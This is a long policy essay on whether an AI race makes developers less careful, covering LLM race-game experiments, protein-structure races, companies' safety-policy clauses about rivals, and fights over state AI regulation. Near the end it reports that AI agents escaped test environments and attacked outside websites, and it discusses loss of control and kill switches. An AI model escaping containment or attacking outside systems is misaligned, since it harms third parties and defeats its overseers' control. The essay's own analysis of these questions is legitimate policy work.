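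The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. It was a very weak predictor for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. As the number of players rose from three to four to five, GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play went from 16 to 27 to 22 percent, while another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, stayed between 84 and 87 percent. But changing the number of players also changed the payments, so this is a poor test of what the formal models predict about extra competitors.

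The wording of the instructions strongly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood what they were doing. The main comprehension test used a different, smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent.

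These results are not evidence about how human executives behave, but they show that the same incentives can produce very different levels of caution, depending on who is playing and how the role is described to them. This counts against the view that being in a race automatically leads to carelessness.

### Racing to publish

Better evidence that competition itself lowers quality comes from outside AI. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit, so a scientist who takes longer risks losing to another team.

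In most sciences, it would be very hard to separate the quality of a piece of work from its importance. Structural biology is unusual because researchers deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which checks each one with the same software. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's measures into an index of quality: how much detail the experimental data can resolve, how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientists had set aside, and how often the protein's backbone bends at implausible angles.

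They then estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone had solved its structure. They used facts such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Their main sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins had about a 10 percent chance of ending up in a race between two teams, against 6 percent for the less important ones. Scientists finished work on the more important proteins about two and a half months sooner, on a stage that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

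Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the structure, a good predictor of difficulty, because important proteins might be harder to solve. This reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. They also compared other labs with structural-genomics consortia, which governments and other funders pay to map as many proteins as possible and which care less about being first. The consortia published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, while other labs did so for 83 percent.

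Quality fell among the consortia too, but much less steeply, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The difference between the two groups implies that competition lowered the quality of the most important structures by 0.4 standard deviations, a little over half of the total effect. The consortia also spent longer on important proteins, while the other labs spent less time on them.

However, when Hill and Stein directly compared structures that had been in a race with structures that had not, they found almost no difference in quality. They explain this by saying that scientists respond to the races they fear, many of which never happen. That is plausible, but it means the main finding depends on a structure's importance being a good stand-in for the fear of competition.

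Hill and Stein randomly assigned 309 structural biologists to imagine a project on which a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely to be working. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. The group with a likely rival also said they would do slightly fewer checks before submitting the paper, such as repeating key experiments, but their score for these checks was only 3.4 percent lower. A larger survey of 8,237 scientists found broadly similar responses in most other fields. Scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, but their answers, taken at face value, suggest that competition hurries people much more than it makes them abandon precautions.

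Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can also fix many mistakes afterward, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but they could not fix the permanent catastrophes in the formal models.

### Clauses about rivals

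The companies' own safety policies provide more direct evidence, because several of them allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that lets it reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

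The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little good unless everyone takes them. Google's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether other companies do something similar. This condition is broader than OpenAI's, which requires a rival to release something dangerous.

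Anthropic made the largest change. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which came into force in February 2026, replaced this pledge with what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls "more flexible responses". The new policy includes a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the July version.

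Anthropic argued in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

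People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters argued about whether such policies had ever promised a pause regardless of what rivals did. One cited an earlier description that included delaying development "if needed", and thought it would be strange to read this as applying only if other companies delayed too.

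The reasoning behind these clauses is similar to Tan's, that holding back achieves little if a rival creates the danger anyway. This is sound for each company separately, but if several companies make their safeguards depend on everyone else's, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer limits how far its own safeguards could fall, but that limit depends on the careless developer's standards.

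OpenAI's and Google's clauses show what the companies want to be free to do, but not that either has lowered a safeguard. Anthropic's revision is stronger evidence because the company withdrew a commitment and gave competition as a reason. However, competition was only one of its reasons, and blaming rivals is convenient for any company. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. That may well be true, but it also shifts responsibility from the companies to governments.

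### Reasons to be careful anyway

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) thought that competition could push AI companies into being less careful than they themselves would like, and argued that the companies could avoid this by cooperating. They acknowledged that companies in most industries compete hard and still sell fairly safe products. Caution can be profitable because customers avoid products they think are dangerous, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can punish those that break the rules.

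AI companies have sometimes held back models. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for nine months because it worried about misuse. OpenAI had no commercial product to protect at the time, so this case is weak evidence of how having customers affects such decisions.

Competition made Google hurry to release a chatbot despite concerns about its reputation. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google executives told staff that the company had been slower to release its own chatbot partly because mistakes would damage its reputation more than a small company's. Two months later, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day as investors reacted to the error.

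Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It later said it began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best systems already available had narrowed. Anthropic's caution delayed Claude's release by about a year but did not stop OpenAI from starting the chatbot boom.

These incentives work best for harms that customers can see and trace to a particular company. They are much weaker for a rare catastrophe, because customers cannot easily tell which lab is more likely to cause one, and no court could make a company pay for damage worth many times its assets. Companies have prepared poorly for such catastrophes, according to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the institute's ratings from summer 2025, in which no company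 scored above a D for its planning against existential risks.

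## How a race steers what gets invented

Competition can affect which projects developers choose, as well as how carefully they carry them out. Critics of racing often claim that rivals invent only what helps them win and neglect slower work that would be worth more. To test this claim, it helps to separate the amount of innovation, such as total research spending, from its direction, or how people divide that effort among possible projects. A race can increase the total and still direct too much of it to the wrong projects.

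### Why rivals crowd into the same projects

Rivals want to know who is ahead, so they watch things they can count. Chatham House has argued that talk of an AI race favours scale over other measures of progress, such as the rule of law or the openness of institutions, that may better predict whether a country will use AI well. Many governments follow their position in AI indexes, and some have made rising in the rankings a policy goal. One index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, gives equal weight to whether a country has an AI strategy and to its rate of internet use, although a government can write a strategy much faster than it can connect its population to the internet.

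In a race, money and talent go to whatever improves the score. If the first to finish takes most of the reward, quick projects become more attractive. After some years, the chosen approach has its own trained staff, suppliers and factories, which any alternative has to compete with. Even people who think the early choice was a mistake may then do best to stick with it.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, modelled how firms choose research projects. They found that firms race towards easy inventions that are worth less, but favour difficult inventions when they can keep a larger part of the value. Competition therefore doesn't always push firms towards projects that are too easy.

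*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives a simple example of the race towards easy projects. During an epidemic, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment drug 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because each partly replaces the other. Together they are therefore worth 10 + 3 = 13 if the vaccine comes first, and 6 + 5 = 11 if the drug comes first.

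Suppose that a firm working on the drug makes progress twice as fast, that delay costs nothing, and that inventors keep the full value of what they invent. Once someone has finished one project, every firm turns to the other and has an equal chance of completing it. The expected payoffs are then:

| Number of firms | Each firm, if all start with the vaccine | One firm that switches to the drug | Each firm, if all start with the drug |
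|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

With five firms, one that switches to the drug has a one in three chance of finishing before the other four complete the vaccine. If it does, it gets 6 and a one in five chance of the remaining 5, or 7 on average. If it doesn't, it has a one in five chance of the remaining 3, or 0.6 on average. Its average payoff is about 2.7, slightly more than if it stayed with the vaccine. Switching is better however many of the others switch, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. All five work on the drug and end up with 2.2 each.

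If there are two firms, each does better to stay with the vaccine as long as the other does too. Each has an even chance of making the second invention, so being first matters less.

Larger rewards can make this worse. If a government doubles the prize for every invention, more firms enter, and each has a smaller chance of making the second invention. According to a version of Bryan and Lemus's abstract that Marginal Revolution (2017) reproduced, patents and prizes may leave society worse off than no policy. To choose the right policy, a government would have to know about inventions that nobody made.

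Other models differ on which projects attract too many people. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, found that competitive markets put too many resources into the areas with the highest returns, where researchers tackle good problems too soon. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, showed that a market may support too little variety in technology. The frontier labs' enormous spending on similar models looks more like a rush to the most lucrative project than to the easiest.

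### Vaccines and quicker drugs in 2020

Bryan and colleagues looked for this effect in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly before governments began to subsidise vaccines heavily. After the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11, 2020, firms went from starting about one project every two days to more than three a day. Vaccines fell from 46 percent of projects before that date to 19 percent afterwards.

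Many of the newcomers had little experience with vaccines, but this can't explain the whole shift. Among firms that had previously worked on both a vaccine and a drug for an infectious disease, the share choosing a vaccine fell from 76 to 51 percent.

Bryan and colleagues then estimated how firms would have divided the work under other conditions. Of the 347 actual projects, 81 were vaccines, while the best division for society would have included about 140. Most of this shortfall arose because a medicine benefits society much more than it profits its inventor (they assumed 2.7 times as much). If inventors had received the full benefit, the number of vaccine projects would have risen to 134. Racing accounted for the remaining six or so, about a tenth of the gap. In a similar comparison between novel drugs and existing drugs put to a new use, racing accounted for about a third of the gap.

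Expectations about competitors had a larger effect. If inventors received the full benefit and the later entrants expected competition to stay at its early, low level, the model produced 166 vaccine projects, more than the ideal number. If the early entrants instead foresaw the rush, it produced only 108.

The estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that the first invention makes all the others worthless, though relaxing that assumption made little difference. They suggest that a race pushes firms towards quicker work, but that without one firms would neglect some valuable projects. A subsidy for starting vaccine projects would have corrected the balance for well under half the cost of a larger reward for the first successful vaccine.

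### From submarines to power stations

An early choice of technology can last for decades, as it did in nuclear power. Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that the light-water reactor came to dominate largely because the US Navy had adopted and developed it for submarines.

A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat and, in most designs, a moderator to slow down neutrons so that they split more uranium. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. In the early 1950s, engineers were also considering graphite, liquid sodium and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Graphite and heavy-water designs could run on natural uranium. Light-water reactors needed enriched uranium, but the United States had already built enrichment plants to make bombs.

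The Navy soon wanted a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, and it wanted one quickly. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, backed a compact design cooled by water under high pressure. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, the national laboratories at Argonne and Oak Ridge worked on the design of the first submarine reactor, and a Westinghouse laboratory built it. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, put to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy tried liquid sodium as the coolant in its second, the Seawolf, but had trouble with leaks and replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one.

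Rivalry with the Soviet Union then influenced the choice of reactor for civilian power. The American government wanted to show that it led in peaceful uses of the atom, and gave Rickover the job of building a power station. His team adapted a reactor intended for an aircraft carrier because this was the fastest way to get a working plant. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in December 1957.

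Companies then enlarged the Navy's design for commercial use. In the 1960s, Westinghouse and General Electric, whose light-water reactor was of a different type, offered complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them to create a market. By the time other designs were ready, utilities and suppliers had years of experience with light water. France gave up its own gas-cooled graphite design in 1969 and switched to light water. The great majority of the world's power reactors are now light-water reactors.

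Cowan explained this by increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose the first plant of one design costs 100, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 percent. The eighth plant then costs about 73. A better design whose first plant costs 90 would be cheaper after the same amount of practice, at about 66, but no single buyer wants to pay 90 to begin that process. (American reactors actually became more expensive in the 1970s, so trained staff and familiar licensing rules may have mattered more than cheaper construction.)

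The Navy's influence on the outcome is well established, but it is harder to show that the result was bad. Cowan reported that experts considered light water inferior to other designs, yet none of the others received as much development, so nobody knows how they would have performed. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors and suffered long delays. Military needs had shaped the alternatives too, since the early British and French graphite reactors made plutonium for weapons. Canada stayed with heavy water, so other countries could choose a different design despite the American head start if they were prepared to pay for their own industry.

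### What military research added

The evidence that military research can help the wider economy is at least as strong. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities to work on technologies such as radar and penicillin. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, call this one of the largest public investments in applied research in American history. They used records of all OSRD-funded inventions to identify the places and technologies that received the most support, then tracked patenting in those places and technologies after the war.

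The places that received more support developed lasting clusters of inventors, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. These effects continued until at least the 1970s, long after the OSRD had closed. Gross and Sampat attribute them mainly to self-reinforcing growth, as firms and skilled workers benefited from being near each other. But Gross and Sampat compare places with each other, so part of one cluster's gain could have come at the expense of another.

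Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied whether public research money replaces private money or attracts more of it. They used data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. Simply comparing public and private spending could mislead, because governments may fund industries where private research is about to grow anyway. They therefore used the changes in defence research that they could predict for each industry, which are less likely to reflect its commercial prospects because governments set defence budgets largely for military reasons.

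In the 2019 version of the study, Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. If a government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $200 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $10 million to $12 million. The additional private research also raised productivity. When one country's government spent more, private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, so some of the benefit went abroad.

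This contradicts the idea that military competition simply uses up resources that would otherwise go to civilian innovation. But the result is about the amount of research in an industry, and a country could gain research in aircraft while losing it in another field that needs the same engineers.

Gross and Sampat found that wartime funding permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies that the OSRD had paid for, which supports part of the critics' case. But the critics go too far in saying that a race "confines" innovation to what the contest needs, since radar and penicillin were also enormously useful in peacetime. There is little sign that the shift led Americans to invent less.

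### Military money in AI research

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines how the Pentagon tries to influence academic research on AI. They collected 7,187 documents inviting researchers to apply for defence funding between 2007 and 2023, used software to sort them by theme, and read a selection closely.

Many of the invitations offered money for basic research, which is supposedly done without a particular application in mind. One fellowship was for "blue sky" work but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. A call for basic research on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, included the suggestion that lidar could help artillery find targets. Widder and colleagues argue that researchers learn to describe their problems in military terms to improve their chances of funding, while the Pentagon takes ideas about what is possible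 from researchers. They call this "mutual enlistment".

They also cite earlier research on the field of natural language processing. The Pentagon changed the field's course by moving from patient, long-term funding to a culture of benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare their systems. This shows how funders can steer research towards what they can measure. However, the Pentagon could have done the same without a foreign rival, because it wanted to see results.

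A funding call shows what officials hoped to get, but an applicant can promise military relevance and then do much the same research as before. Widder and colleagues did not trace what researchers did with the money, and they present their reading as only indicative. The money's influence probably varies a lot between universities. Carnegie Mellon, a leading centre of AI research, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon.

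Across AI as a whole, military funding is now much smaller than commercial funding. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research and development for 2024. Bego's Chatham House paper (2026) reports that defence technology start-ups raised about $7.7 billion in the United States and Europe between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Large American technology companies spent over $300 billion in 2025 on data centres and other infrastructure.

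Moretti and colleagues' estimate would be a poor guide here. Federal AI contracts and grants have averaged less than $2 billion a year, so a 10 percent increase would be under $200 million. It is hard to believe that this would cause a 5 percent increase in private investment in American AI, which would be more than $14 billion at last year's level.

Bego thinks defence spending could make AI development more varied by helping smaller countries build their own industries. This has some precedent, since semiconductors, GPS and the internet all grew out of American military contracts. But countries that want to be self-sufficient may also spend their money duplicating each other's work, and end up with systems that don't work together. Bego calls these conclusions speculative.

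Governments can also influence AI without paying for most of it. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that geopolitical competition makes states want more control over private developers, while rapid technological change makes them depend more on those developers' expertise. Johansen and Kruck expect strict rules, backed by monitoring and penalties, when both pressures are strong. A race could then bring more regulation, but the rules would aim to secure the technology for the state and keep it from rivals, rather than to protect the public.

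### The share that goes to safety

The theory predicts that a race would neglect safety research, because the work is often slow, its success is hard to measure, and a lab that publishes a useful method helps its competitors too. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research articles published from 2017 to 2022, though the annual number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over that period.

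Nearly all of those articles appeared before ChatGPT, so the figure is weak evidence about the present race. It also leaves out what companies do not publish, and it depends on what counts as safety research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Computing power would be a better measure for frontier labs, because their experiments need so much of it, but there is less public information about how they divide it. The 5 percent for safety in Gan's model of three racing labs was an assumption. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. This shows that safety research can get far less computing power than a company publicly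 promised, but not that competition with other labs was the reason.

If the results from Covid-19 are any guide, ending the race would correct only part of the neglect. A lab would still pay the full cost of its safety research, while most of the benefit went to others. Bryan and colleagues recommend paying specifically for valuable projects that firms avoid. For AI, that would mean funding safety research directly, since general subsidies would attract more competitors and could strengthen the incentive to work on quicker projects.

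## How the claim of a race is used against regulation, and what regulation survives it

Laws could require AI labs to be careful, which funding safety research would not do. In Washington, opponents of such laws often argue that strict rules would let China pull ahead. They have won some fights over AI rules with this argument and lost others. In June 2026, the US government itself forced one of America's most capable models offline for 19 days.

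### Three premises

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should win the AI race first and write the rules later, and that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight would. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sets aside whether there really is a race and asks whether deregulation would make the winner more secure. It would do so only if three premises all hold.

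One premise of the argument against regulation is that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. Abiri points out that in January 2024 the best American model was 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7 percent, although American AI had attracted almost 12 times as much private investment as Chinese AI in 2024. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, models that anyone can download, and researchers who take their knowledge to new jobs.

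These figures show that a particular advance spreads quickly, but the lead need not disappear, because the leader keeps advancing too. US government evaluators put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind in May 2026. In July they judged another comparable to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive.

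The argument also assumes that rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that good rules often impose little burden and can even save time. After Congress began reforming drug reviews in 1992, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A British financial regulator cut authorisation times by 40 percent for firms that tested their products under its supervision. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

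This evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. A review of 9.9 months would use up most or all of an American lead of six to 12 months. Abiri also notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, by about six months. This shows that China regulates AI, but also that regulation can delay a company's product. Abiri also offers, as early evidence on AI rules, a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors said regulatory clarity was the main driver of growth, but that survey was about digital assets.

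A better reply is that the delay depends on the rule. A company that has to publish its safety plan and report accidents can still release a model on the day it chooses, while one that needs permission first may wait months.

The last premise is that a country gains more security from being first than it loses from lightly governed AI. Abiri argues that the country would end up less secure. Without oversight, AI would soon make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, later help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually escape human control. Because capabilities spread within months, a country that races would also equip its adversaries.

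Supporters of racing can also use that last point in their favour. If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, safeguards on American models protect people less, and it becomes more important to have the best defences early. This argument works fairly well for cyberattacks, because a defender with a head start can repair software before attackers get the same tools, but it doesn't work for loss of control, where the danger comes from the leader's own system.

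### Who benefits

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, argues that the big American AI firms gain most from the claim of a race. In its view, the claim attracts government support, makes calls for accountability look like attacks on the national interest, and makes the firms appear too strategically important to fail.

Companies used the argument before the current AI boom. Abiri recounts that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. According to AI Now, the arms race was also a key argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. OpenAI has since argued that national security requires letting AI companies train on copyrighted work.

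In March 2025, OpenAI and Google wrote to the White House about its planned AI strategy. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws on frontier models.

All this establishes a motive for making the claim, but the claim could still be true. AI Now doesn't show that the argument caused the earlier bills to fail, and most bills in Congress fail anyway. The claim doesn't always help the industry either, since the government has used it to justify export controls that shut Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market. And a company can believe in the race and still want rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, yet Anthropic later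 backed California's AI safety law.

### The campaign against state laws

On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, had announced it with a call to "outrace" China instead of imposing "European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that America wanted to win. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

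Two weeks later, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said America needed to avoid losing to China. The vote is poor evidence that most members wanted the moratorium, because it was one clause in an enormous tax and spending bill that passed by a single vote. Senators from both parties had accepted that there was a race. Even so, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the clause, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

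The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, later that month. The plan recommended steering AI-related federal money away from states with burdensome rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. This was milder than the moratorium on state regulation that the San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) said it called for. The plan also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, so the administration was already treating security checks differently from other regulation.

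Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that another attempt at preemption, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed. On December 11, Trump issued an executive order instead, citing competition with China as a reason. Under the order, a Justice Department task force would challenge "onerous" state laws, and states that kept them could lose federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states.

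The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list of offending laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, in a document with no legal force.

Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto. By then, the president had accepted the race argument, but the main state laws it was used against still stood.

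### The case for one national rule

Some arguments for preemption have nothing to do with China. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued that developing frontier models is plainly interstate commerce and that the national security risks are a federal responsibility. (The blogger thezvi quotes the argument at length in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.) If each state writes its own rules for the same model, the developer may have to follow the strictest, and one state's legislature could end up setting national policy.

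At a debate on December 1, 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He expected such conflicts to hurt small businesses most and to drive some services out of states where compliance is difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

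That concern applies much less to the frontier safety laws, which target the largest developers. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is also weak support for it. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

People who cite the race against regulation argue that falling behind would be a worse mistake than regulating too weakly. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of preemption, warned against letting "fifty different state laws" put America behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The most persuasive version of the argument is that Congress can tighten weak rules later but may never recover a lost lead, because the first country to build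 very powerful AI could use it to pull further ahead. A government might reasonably accept some fraud and some faulty chatbots to avoid losing that lead. The argument no longer holds if weak rules could also allow something irreversible, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can shut down.

A national rule could also be strict. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unions and consumer groups still objected to restricting the states. Doug Fiefia,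 a Republican state legislator from Utah, later said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when he made the same objection at the December debate.

Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which would also bar states from adding certain obligations. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead alone, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

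Within 18 months, the leading proposal in Congress went from a ten-year ban that set no federal safety rules to a national minimum. The bill isn't law, and Trahan had not released the full text of the new version by late November.

### Rules made during the race

The China argument has had little influence in California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for the largest models. In September 2025, he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company lobbied against SB 53 and said they preferred uniform federal rules.

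Much of the competition that influenced California's AI laws was with other states. Companies threatened to leave, a threat that would be just as effective if China had no AI industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025), activists believed that this persuaded politicians to weaken or drop some protections. Newsom vetoed a bill that year that would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots, but the reason he gave was that it might keep minors from using AI at all.

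New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar frontier safety law in December 2025, days after Trump's order against such laws. Illinois also has such a law.

Newsom became much bolder in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked outside websites. That month he signed two laws creating a system of independent AI auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. He also ordered state agencies to work out how to require a kill switch, a measure in the bill he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributed this change of mind to growing public alarm.

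The resulting proposals, published on November 18, go further than the vetoed bill. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing during training and deployment, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). That cap would directly limit how fast companies could advance, which no existing American frontier law does. The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

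The European Union's AI Act is a more mixed case. It came into force in August 2024, even though Altman had warned the year before that OpenAI might leave Europe. By April 2025, the European Commission had announced that it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI and was asking companies how to make compliance less burdensome. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but that November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It did so partly because of worries about competitiveness and partly because the technical standards that companies would need to follow were late.

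China has regulated chatbots throughout the AI race. When it finalised its rules on generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that everything a model generated be true. It kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri thinks China softened the rules because it wanted to compete, but admits the evidence is circumstantial because Beijing makes policy in private.

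China's remaining rules are strict. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that registration has become a licensing system that lets the Chinese government veto any AI product offered to the public. By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration. Competition may have made the process quicker, but the Communist Party kept control over what the models can output.

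### The White House as gatekeeper

The clearest example of the race argument changing a rule comes from Washington in May 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House drafted an order on testing such models. Developers would have voluntarily submitted them to the government 14 to 90 days before public release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

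Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI on May 21 with a few hours' notice. He said that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Twelve days later, he signed a version that allows the government up to 30 days.

The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. The draft's 90 days ended with public release, while the 30 days end when the developer first shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be earlier. The draft was also already mild, since developers would have taken part voluntarily. The race argument delayed and trimmed the scheme, but Trump still signed it.

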